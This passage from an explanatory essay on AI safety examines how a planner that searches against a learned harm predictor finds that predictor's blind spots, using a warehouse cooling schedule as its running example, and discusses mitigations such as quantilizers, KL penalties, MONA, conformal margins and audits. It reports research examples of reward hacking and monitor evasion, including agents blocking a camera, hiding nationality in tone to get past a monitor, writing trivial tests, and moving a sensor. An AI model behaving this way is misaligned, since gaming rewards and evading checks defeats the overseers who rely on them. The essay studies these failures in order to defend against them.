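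The evidence is strongest for the general claim that selection inflates a learned score. That evidence comes from the molecule studies and from experiments on reward models and on language models that rewrite their own instructions. These cover different models and kinds of search, and some checked results against something better than another model's rating, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. But in all of them the planner maximized the score that contained the errors.

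The evidence on screened harm is much thinner. Younger's study measured real contacts after plans had passed the screen, but it covered only two simulated courses, with one trained model for each setting. It found few unwarned violations with a reasonable margin and many violations with no margin. Neither the bandit experiment nor Zhao and colleagues' tests of language-model agents involved a planner that compares many candidates. None of these results gives a reliable estimate of screened harm for an agent that chooses the best of thousands of varied, open-ended actions.

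Wang and colleagues recommend judging separately how directly a study supports a claim and at what level it measures the outcome. The levels run from a model's predictions, through the choice of a plan and the system's behaviour, to events in real operation. The Hugging Face incident happened in real operation, but it is very indirect evidence about predictor errors. The molecule studies compare predictors directly, but mostly at the level of predictions. A realistic outcome can make evidence seem stronger than it is if nobody measured the step the argument depends on.

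These experiments did not measure how prediction error varies with task value among actions that pass. Gao, Ding and colleagues measured cost errors without grouping them by reward, and Younger counted unwarned contacts without grouping them by predicted return. Both kinds of experiment already produce most of the data needed for this comparison. In Younger's simulator, for example, researchers could adapt the test proposed earlier for the warehouse. They would take passing plans from each level of predicted return, run them all from the same starting positions, and count the contacts. If contacts became more frequent as predicted return rose, the next step would be to repeat the test with a planner that does not receive the predictor's verdicts, because the samplers in Younger's study adjust their search to favour plans that pass.

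## Limiting how hard the planner searches

After the experiments, the warehouse still has no reliable estimate of how often its most profitable schedules would spoil food. But it can limit the damage by selecting less strongly for savings, which doesn't require changing the predictor or knowing where its blind spots are.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule called the quantilizer. It ranks a base policy's actions by value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. (This is different from the q in the best-of-N bound, which was the rate of undetected harm.) MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it picks the most valuable action that the base policy ever takes.

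Suppose the base policy chooses action a with probability p(a). The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1. It therefore chooses a with a probability, P(a), of at most p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the action does, and is never negative, then:

expected harm = Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

The last sum is the base policy's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. Like the best-of-N bound, this bound holds no matter how value and prediction error are related.

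Suppose the warehouse applies this rule to the base policy's schedules that pass the screen, and 1 in 100,000 of those would spoil the food. With q = 0.01, the risk of spoilage is at most 1 in 1,000. It is that high only if all the undetected harmful schedules are among the top 1% by savings. If harm is unrelated to savings, the risk stays at 1 in 100,000.

Picking the best of 100 schedules has the same bound, but the quantilizer's choice ranks higher on average, at the 99.5th percentile rather than the 99th. According to MIRI, no other rule with the same limit on harm does better. More search doesn't loosen the bound. If the planner drew 10,000 schedules and picked at random from the best 100, no schedule would become more than 100 times as likely to be chosen.

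The planner could get the same distribution by drawing schedules until it finds one whose saving is in the base policy's top 1%. This means stopping at "good enough", but the guarantee holds only if the draws come from the base policy. If the planner writes its own proposals, the first one that is good enough may be the wide swing.

The next table shows how much smaller the savings get when the search is limited, if savings among the passing schedules are normally distributed with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

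| Rule | Average saving | Upper bound on undetected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base policy (q = 1) | 2.0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| q = 0.1 | 5.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| q = 0.01 | 7.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| q = 0.001 | 8.7% | 1 in 100 |
| Best of 10,000 | 9.7% | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in the bound brings a smaller gain in savings. The wide swing, at 22%, is ten standard deviations above the average, so this base policy would practically never propose it. It would also practically never propose an equally unusual schedule that kept the food fresh.

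The best q depends on how severe the harm is. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, subtracts the worst possible hidden loss from the expected value. If spoiled food costs as much as 100 days of electricity, the base policy's hidden loss averages 0.1% of a day's bill. The guaranteed net saving is then 1.9% for imitation and 4.5% for q = 0.1, but q = 0.01 could produce a net loss of up to 2.7%. The post concludes that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

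### What the base policy has to provide

The warehouse would need about 300,000 schedules without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the base policy's rate of undetected harm is below 1 in 100,000. At one schedule a day, that would take more than 800 years, so the warehouse would have to pool data from many warehouses or rely on simulations.

The base policy must also be safe when its actions are repeated and combined. The daily bounds add up as before, to 36.5% over a year for q = 0.01, but combinations of actions can be much worse. Suppose the food survives one of the warmest 1% of the operators' schedules but not three in a row. Operators who choose independently each day would pick three in a row in only one in a million three-day periods, but a 0.01-quantilizer would pick one every day if the warmest schedules also save the most.

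The warehouse could restore the bound by quantilizing whole three-day plans, which would limit the risk to 1 in 10,000. But good days and bad days partly cancel out in the operators' plans, so the top 1% of three-day plans would save only 5.1% a day, compared with 7.3% for daily choices. The top 1% of 30-day plans would save 3.0% a day, not much more than the operators save.

The bound also covers only harm, but a quantilizer can lose unrecorded benefits too. Some of the operators' expensive schedules might include extra cooling that keeps food fresh for later customers, and a ranking by savings would drop those schedules. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a guarantee on overall performance requires a ceiling on hidden benefits. If both hidden benefits and hidden losses can be unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. If the losses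 have a limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or fully maximizing.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being further to the right, so the fully optimized agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimized agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and kept scoring.

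The quantilizers did better than the optimized agents on the real aim in all three tasks. Only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping task, clearly beat imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The performance guarantee applied only to pinball, so it didn't predict where the method would work best. The networks learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded runs and only approximated the top fraction. The tests used a flawed reward, not a harm screen.

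### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use a softer limit. During training, they subtract from the reward a constant, β, times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes this penalized reward. Under that policy, each action's probability is its base probability times exp(R/β), where R is the action's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If β is 2 percentage points of savings and one schedule saves 10 points more than another, the ratio of the first schedule's probability to the second's grows by a factor of about 148. An action that the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero.

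The penalty can help when the reward is unreliable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. After the reward model was retrained to give more cautious scores, the policy did better without the penalty.

But the penalty limits only an average over all actions, and Kwa and colleagues found that this leaves a loophole when errors are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than under the base policy. If the base policy spoils food once in 100,000 decisions, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 could spoil it in 12% of decisions. A quantilizer with the same divergence (q = 0.37) could spoil it at most once in 37,000 decisions.

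### Why an imitator leaves room for new behaviour

Nobody can write down exactly what the human operators would do, so developers usually train a model to imitate them and penalize departures from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a planner can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the operators. Suppose the operators never switch off the compressors at noon, but the imitator gives this a 1% chance. The imitator still matches the operators well. But a planner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the operators, because it sometimes does something they never do.

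The problem is worse in situations that the records don't cover. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable theory of the operators' behaviour and gives shorter theories more prior weight. For any theory that fits the records, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the first day above 40 °C outside, and then predicts that the operators will do whatever saves the most. Both theories fit the records equally well, because the event has never happened. The second theory is only slightly longer, because "save as much as possible" is a short instruction. If the change adds 20 binary digits, the second theory has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

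A planner could therefore start maximizing savings on the first such day and continue for years without its total KL divergence from the imitator ever exceeding about 14. Nearly all of that comes from the initial switch. More records of ordinary days would not help much, because no ordinary day contradicts the second theory. As more days are recorded, the simplest new events stop being new, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly.

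This argument applies to an indifferent search because the planner needs no information about the harm predictor. A tight enough limit on the total divergence would still prevent the switch, but it would also prevent many useful changes. The ideal imitator cannot be computed, so the researchers looked for similar behaviour in a real language model.

The researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, to write a student's lines in a conversation, and trained an agent based on the same model to write the teacher's. The agent's reward depended on a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation to 10 or 20.

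With the limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used up much of the permitted divergence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. With the limit of 10, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the conversations, it preferred the original model's teacher over the agent 89% of the time with the limit of 20, and 85% of the time with the limit of 10.

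In longer conversations, the silences were at least as frequent, even though the limit allowed less divergence per word. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per word. They acknowledge that their models were too weak to show the exact failure the theorem describes, and the silent teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous. But the experiment shows that a policy can change its behaviour drastically while its divergence from an imitator stays fairly small.

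They propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a credible set of theories about the operators, chosen with the same kind of cutoff as in the Bayesian bound on harm, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories assigns. If one credible theory assigns zero probability to the operators switching off the compressors at noon, the imitator does too, and any limit on KL divergence rules that action out. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true theory is in the set, a planner that stays within the limit relative to this imitator also stays within it relative to the operators themselves.

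In theory, the system needs help less and less often. But Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal, because they had no practical way to approximate the imitator. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but hesitate to recommend using it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Approving one step at a time

Suppose the planner moves a temperature sensor next to a cooling vent on Monday. The sensor now reads colder than the store really is, so the planner can cool the store less for the rest of the week. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits Monday's action with the later savings, so the planner learns to move the sensor.

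*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes this credit. For each action, the agent gets only the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Moving the sensor increases the agent's reward only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

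Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed these tests but did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on the withheld tests.

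In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then based its decision on the new text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model avoided mentioning nationality but described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's score barely changed.

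In the third task, an agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

These results show that the method can work, but the researchers built each task to reward cheating, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps. In one version of the loan task, the agent again hid nationality in the tone when the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen model would make from each rewritten text. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible, without using its actual results.

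MONA does not prevent harm within a single step. If one step is a full day's schedule, an overseer who misses the danger of the wide swing will approve the schedule, but if each step lasts an hour, she can object when the store reaches 5 °C with the compressors still off. MONA also changes only training, so a planner that searches over whole weeks after deployment would need a similar restriction on that search.

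The method makes agents worse at tasks whose best early steps look pointless or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in a Go match against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. A baffling move that wins at Go is a good one because the rules define winning exactly, but a baffling schedule with a high score may exploit a mistake in the score. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because those systems could do only limited damage. The Hugging Face break-in the following year is a reason to reconsider that advice for agents with broad access to computers.

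### When the loss is small

A company may want a capable planner because it finds schedules that people miss, and these limits rule out many of those schedules. But much of a planner's value may come from choosing reliably among familiar options. If a base model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 10 and the planner can recognize a good solution, a 0.1-quantilizer will solve it nearly every time, with at most ten times the base model's risk. Results from Yue and colleagues suggest that much of what language models gain from reinforcement learning is this kind of reliability. Routine programming, paperwork and most building control probably also depend mainly on choosing well among known methods.

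Limiting the search also loses little if further search wouldn't bring much real benefit, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also discusses. The limit then lowers the score but not the real value. But if the warehouse measures savings accurately, the limit gives up real savings.

The loss is largest when only a rare action succeeds, because a quantilizer caps the probability of good actions as well as harmful ones. If the base policy finds the one workable solution once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000. Finding a new proof, developing a new drug or beating a skilled opponent can all depend on such rare actions. For proofs and drugs, developers could search without a limit and check the result with a proof checker or a laboratory test before anyone relies on it. That isn't possible when the agent has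 to act immediately, as in a fast-moving contest.

Competition matters most when someone else bears the harm. In the earlier table, a rival that picks the best of 10,000 schedules saves 2.4 points more than a company with q = 0.01. If spoiled food costs each of them 100 days of electricity, the harder search is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1 in 4,000 to the daily risk of spoilage. A company that pays for its own spoiled food therefore has a good reason to keep the limit. But if customers become ill and nobody traces the cause, the rival keeps the savings and the customers bear the harm. Liability, insurance or a common rule would then have to give companies a reason to keep the limit.

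Even a careful company may relax its limit gradually. Moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 immediately adds 1.4 points to the savings, while the added risk may not cause a visible failure for months. The pressure to relax the limit is greatest in contests where a small lead decides who wins, and in many of these the limit also reduces performance the most.

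## Correcting the predictor for selection

Limiting the search lowers the savings even when the predictor is right. The warehouse could instead leave the planner unchanged and change how the screen uses the predictor's estimates, or what the predictor learns from. Either change also makes the screen reject some harmless schedules.

### Margins that grow with uncertainty

Suppose the predictor forecasts a range of possible bacteria counts for the end of a schedule. The screen could pass the schedule if the average forecast is within the permitted limit, if the average plus some multiple of the standard deviation is within it, or if the chance of exceeding it is small enough. Kim and Jang compared these three rules on problems with a budget in place of a harm limit.

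In a simulation of sepsis patients, researchers used the rules to choose among 21 treatment strategies under a limit on the number of treatments. They added random errors of 15% to the true outcomes and treatment numbers. The rule that limited the average number of treatments chose a strategy whose true average was over the limit in up to 18.7% of cases, depending on the limit. The probability rule, which capped the chance of exceeding the limit at 20%, never chose such a strategy. But survival under the probability rule was 9 to 27 percentage points lower than under the best strategy that met the limit on average, compared with 1 to 4 points lower under the rule that limited the average. At one limit, the probability rule excluded five of the 12 strategies that met it on average.

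Most of this loss occurred because the probability rule is stricter than a rule based only on the average, even when predictions are perfect. Averaged over the budgets, the probability rule lost 14.3 points with no added error and 18.0 points with errors of 30%.

Kim and Jang also applied the rules to data from a trial of Drink Less, an app that helps people cut down on alcohol. The budget was 15 notifications per person, and the outcome was how often people used the app soon after a notification was due.

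| Rule | A strategy passes if | Estimated uses of the app | Estimated chance of an overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | its average cost is within budget | 2.66 | 14.9% |
| Average plus margin | its average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation is within budget | 2.28 | 9.9% |
| Probability | its chance of an overrun is at most 20% | 2.63 | 11.5% |

The probability rule's practical advantage is that its setting has a plain meaning. A manager can decide to accept overruns in 20% of cases, but has no obvious reason to choose a margin of 0.5 standard deviations over 0.25. When the researchers compared the two rules at the same actual risk of an overrun, outcomes differed by less than 1 percentage point in three of four simulated environments. In the fourth, the margin rule did 5.3 points better because of a single choice at one budget.

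The warehouse's original screen resembles the probability rule, since it compares an estimated probability of spoilage with 0.05. This allows for chance in whether the food spoils, but not for error in the estimate. One way to allow for that error is to train several predictors and require more caution where they disagree. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do this for agents that learn from recorded data, judging a policy's safety by the average of several cost estimates plus k times their standard deviation.

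Suppose five predictors put the risk of a schedule at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 13%. The average is 4%, which is below a 5% threshold. The standard deviation is about 4.6 points, so with k = 2 the screen adds two standard deviations to the average, gets about 13%, and rejects the schedule.

Guo and colleagues point out that costs need this treatment more than rewards do because the cost limit is a fixed number. An underestimated cost can take a policy over the limit even when the actions are ranked correctly, whereas an error in the reward estimates does no damage if the ranking stays correct.

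In the main comparison, only this method, out of seven, kept its policies within the cost limit on all four simulated robot tasks. On one task, another method also met the limit and earned a higher reward, 0.80 against 0.74. Besides using the margin, the method trains its cost estimates to err on the high side and keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. The main follow-up tests varied the cost limit and how closely the policy had to follow recorded behaviour, but not the margin, so its own contribution is unclear.

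### When the predictor is confident and wrong

In the earlier case B, where harm rises with value, the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 at every value. A correct estimate of the uncertainty therefore gives every candidate the same margin. With a margin of two standard deviations, the harmful share of passing candidates falls from 41% to about 5% at v = 2, and from 55% to about 10% at v = 3. The share still rises with value, and the value-dependent threshold was meant to counter this rise. Adding the margin also rejects about three-quarters of the harmless candidates at v = 2 that the plain screen would have passed.

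In case C, where the predictor also underestimates the harm of valuable candidates, 41% of the candidates that pass at v = 2 are harmful even with the same margin. Disagreement between predictors doesn't reveal a mistake they share. If all five see only the daily average temperature, they may all rate the wide swing at about 2%, so the margin would be close to zero where the warehouse needs it most.

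Kim and Jang tested the probability rule under systematic error. When every cost in the sepsis simulation was underestimated by 10%, the rule still never chose an over-budget strategy. It chose one in 0.7% of cases when costs were underestimated by 30%, and in 33.1% when they were underestimated by 50%.

Errors concentrated on a few strategies were damaging even when the average error was much lower. In a simulation built on intensive-care records, one fitted model underestimated costs by 5% overall but by 28% for four neighbouring strategies. It overestimated the cost of another strategy by 79%. With that model, the probability rule chose an over-budget strategy in 12 to 15% of cases. A developer who checked only the average error would have expected the rule to work.

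### Margins taken from measured errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from the predictor's past errors instead of its stated confidence. Suppose the warehouse tests 99 schedules that the predictor did not train on and measures how far it underestimated bacterial growth in each. The warehouse sorts these underestimates from smallest to largest and adds the 95th to every new prediction. If a new schedule comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The true growth therefore has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the corrected prediction, however bad the predictor is.

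The planner's choice does not come from the same source, because the planner picked it for its savings. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset on which a conformal method had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the compounds it confidently labelled active were mislabelled.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, adapt the method to this situation. Their example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design a better protein. They weight each measured protein by the probability that the design process would propose it, divided by the probability that it would appear in the original data. Errors on proteins like the new design therefore count for more. Since the training data also influence the design, they recompute the weights with each data point left out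 in turn. A warehouse can skip this last step if it sets aside test schedules that neither the planner nor the predictor has used.

The guarantee holds only if the original data could have included anything the design process might propose. If the operators would never have run the wide swing, no weighting of their records can extend the guarantee to it. Designs that are possible but very rare in the data get wide margins. When a planner picks the best of 100 schedules, the earlier formula for best-of-N selection gives the very top schedule a weight of about 100. If 1,000 schedules have been tested and their weights average about 1, this new schedule accounts for about 9% of the total weight. That is more than the permitted 5%, so the method can't rule out any result, and the screen has to refuse the schedule.

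Fannjiang and colleagues applied the method to 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness. They trained models on 96 to 384 of them. Their design algorithm had a setting for how strongly it favoured high predictions, and they recommend choosing that setting based on the width of the margins. For the warehouse, this would mean increasing N only while the margins stayed narrow enough to be useful.

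Jin and Ren instead compare the chosen case only with tested cases that the same rule would have chosen. They swap each tested case with the chosen one, run the selection again, and keep the tested case if the rule picks it. For the warehouse planner, a tested schedule is kept if it passes the screen and saves more than the runner-up. The margin then has the promised accuracy among selected schedules. The tested schedules and the planner's candidates must still come from the same source, so the guarantee covers a planner that ranks ordinary schedules but not one that invents new kinds.

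The guarantee also limits the failure rate across all the schedules the planner selects, not just among those the warehouse runs. Suppose the corrected bound fails for 5% of selected schedules, and the warehouse runs only the 10% whose bound is under the limit. In the worst case, the warehouse runs every schedule whose bound fails, and half the schedules it runs are harmful.

### Rare and irreversible harms

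A conformal method needs at least 999 comparable tests to set a margin that fails at most once in 1,000 cases. It ranks the errors from those tests and uses the error at a required rank as the margin. With fewer tests, that rank is beyond the largest error, so the margin is infinite.

Selection greatly increases the number of tested schedules the warehouse needs. Under Jin and Ren's approach, only about 2 in 101 tested schedules that pass the screen would beat the runner-up among 100 candidates, so the warehouse would need about 50,000 such schedules to have 999 that count. For the best of 10,000 candidates, it would need about 5 million. The weighted method also needs many tests, about 100,000 for a schedule with a weight of 100.

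These guarantees also limit how often failures happen over many decisions, which helps little if the first failure is a disaster. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes a method that searches for the best option by trying one after another and adjusts its safety estimates after each trial. It keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen rate without assuming anything about how harm varies between options, but that rate has to be above zero. Earlier methods aim for no unsafe trials, but most need to know in advance how smoothly harm changes from one option to a similar one.

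A food company could accept a few spoiled pallets to calibrate a predictor of spoilage, but nobody could calibrate a predictor of fatal poisonings this way, because the method requires data from the failures it is supposed to prevent.

### Retraining on the planner's proposals

If a trial shows that the wide swing spoils food, the warehouse can add the schedule and its result to the predictor's training data. The new data then cover the region the planner searches.

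Retraining works only if the predictor can represent the difference between harmful and harmless schedules. Suppose it sees only the daily average temperature, and its records contain 100 days at a steady 3 °C, one of which spoiled food, and 10 trials of the wide swing, six of which did. It can't tell the two schedules apart, so it gives both a spoilage risk of 7 in 110, or 6.4%. The screen now blocks the wide swing, but it also blocks the steady schedule that the operators have used for years. Even a predictor that sees hourly temperatures might generalize too far and reject the mild night cooling that safely saves 6%.

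In Kim and Jang's simulations, whether more data helped depended on the form of the model. In the sepsis simulation, they could estimate the outcome of each treatment by simple counting, and increasing the number of patient records from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the average-cost rule's overruns from 18.6% to 2.9%. In a simulation of tumour growth, they had to fit more restrictive models, and adding records did not reduce the bias in the cost estimates.

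After each round of retraining, the planner searches again and may choose a remaining blind spot. Suppose 50 blind spots all offer larger savings than any safe schedule. If each round repairs only the blind spot the planner found, the planner will propose 50 harmful schedules in a row. If each repair also removes a fifth of the others, the process takes about 12 rounds. Retraining can also create new blind spots, because changing a network to correct one estimate alters others.

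The evidence on whether the cycle stabilizes is indirect. The safe-exploration method by Gao, Ding and colleagues stores the unsafe situations that the latest policy visited, and adds more to a new situation's estimated cost the more closely it resembles them. The method increases the addition when the estimates have been too low and reduces it when they have been too high. The researchers prove that the estimates converge, partly because the addition shrinks over time. They do not prove that a new search for reward would find no further errors, and their agents learned from more violations in simulation than would be acceptable in a real warehouse.

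*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger result for a process that starts from behaviour known to be safe. The agent has a cautious fallback policy and a model of its surroundings that includes uncertainty estimates. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the fallback policy. If that forecast plus the harm so far reaches the budget, it switches to the fallback policy immediately. In the warehouse, the compressors could stay off for another hour only if the operators' usual settings could still save the food afterwards.

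New data narrow the model's uncertainty, so the agent can gradually try more. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the harm budget and performance approaches that of the best safe policy. In simulation, the method was safer and performed better than its competitors, and they also tried it on real hardware. The proof requires a safe fallback policy, a known limit on how sharply results can change between similar actions, and correct uncertainty estimates for all actions. A predictor that is confident and wrong about the wide swing doesn't meet the last condition.

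The warehouse also has to decide whether to train the predictor or the planner on the results. If it labels a proposed schedule with what happened to the food and trains only the predictor on that label, the planner still searches only for savings. Training the planner on which schedules passed risks the learned exploitation described earlier.

Wendl and colleagues do let the policy learn from the safety check. The policy's simulated runs end wherever the fallback would take over, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when that brings more reward. Their guarantee still holds under this training as long as the model's stated uncertainties are correct. If the model were overconfident somewhere, the same training could teach the policy to go there.

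### Asking a mentor

The screen could also refuse any schedule too unlike its training data, or send it to a person. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter analyse an idealized agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of a set of credible world models, much as the credible-theories rule does for harm. At each step, it can instead let a mentor act, which may be a person or a policy that people already trust.

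"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events in a chosen class, with a probability as high as its designers want, without anyone having to define which events would be bad. The agent also comes to perform at least as well as its mentor, and it defers to the mentor less and less often. These results hold even for a capable agent in a complex world, provided the agent's set of models is broad enough. The agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of models, so it serves as a guide to approximations.

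This caution prevents good surprises as well as bad ones. Running the store at −1 °C overnight would be unprecedented whether it kept the lettuce fresh or froze it. The agent could use such schedules only after the mentor had shown that something similar was safe, so the warehouse would find new savings only as fast as people tried new things.

The mentor also has to know what is safe. An operator asked about the wide swing may notice that the average is 3 °C and approve it, making the same mistake as the predictor. Schedules are escalated because they are unfamiliar, so the operator's experience is least useful for them. A food scientist would judge the wide swing better, but an AI agent that writes software could propose a change whose effects no reviewer understands.

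Search can exploit a reviewer's random errors too. Suppose an operator wrongly approves 5% of the harmful schedules she sees, and the planner submits 20 slight variations of the wide swing. If her errors are independent, there is a 64% chance she approves at least one. The warehouse should therefore apply a refusal of one schedule to all close variations of it.

When nobody understands an action, a small reversible trial can supply the label instead of an opinion. The warehouse could run the wide swing on one pallet and count the bacteria. If no such trial is possible, an honest mentor will say she doesn't know, and the system should count that as a refusal. Refusal also requires a safe default, as in Younger's robot tests, but an agent controlling a fast-moving vehicle may have no harmless way to wait for an answer.

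### An audit plan

All of these corrections need to be tested on the schedules the planner chooses. The warehouse could do this by extending the earlier trial, which grouped schedules by savings, as follows.

1. Fix the planner, predictor, corrections and threshold before the audit, and keep the results out of the planner's training.
2. Run the planner with N at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, in different seasons and with different stock, and record the schedule it chooses each time.
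3. Test these schedules on real food, along with the earlier trial's random samples from each band of savings.
4. Compare the average prediction error and the share of harmful schedules across the values of N as well as across the bands.
5. Test a sample of the schedules that the screen blocked, and count the harmless ones.

If underestimates grow with savings, the screen needs a correction that depends on value. If the harmful share rises with N, the warehouse should keep N below the level where that share becomes unacceptable.

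The number of trials needed depends on the harm rate the warehouse needs to rule out. If 1 in 1,000 chosen schedules were harmful, the probability of seeing no harm in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 harmless trials in a row therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the warehouse expects an occasional failure, it has to plan a larger audit from the start.

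| Harmful cases allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

It should choose one row in advance, because adding cases after each failure until the result looks acceptable would lower the confidence below 95%. A safe system can also fail the audit by bad luck. If the true rate of harmful schedules is 1 in 10,000, an audit of 3,000 cases still has a 26% chance of finding at least one.

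The figure of 3,000 cases is for a single band of savings or a single value of N. To be 95% confident about three such groups at once, the warehouse would need about 4,100 harmless cases in each. The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 slight variations of one schedule would show little about other schedules.

If each trial takes five days and the warehouse has 20 chambers, 3,000 trials take 750 days. The warehouse could shorten the audit by recording how close each batch came to the permitted bacteria count, then estimating how often a batch would exceed it. That estimate depends on how counts are distributed above the largest one measured, which a small sample can't establish. If a harm can't be staged even in a small chamber, the trials can cover only early signs of danger, and the warehouse would need separate evidence that those signs precede the harm.
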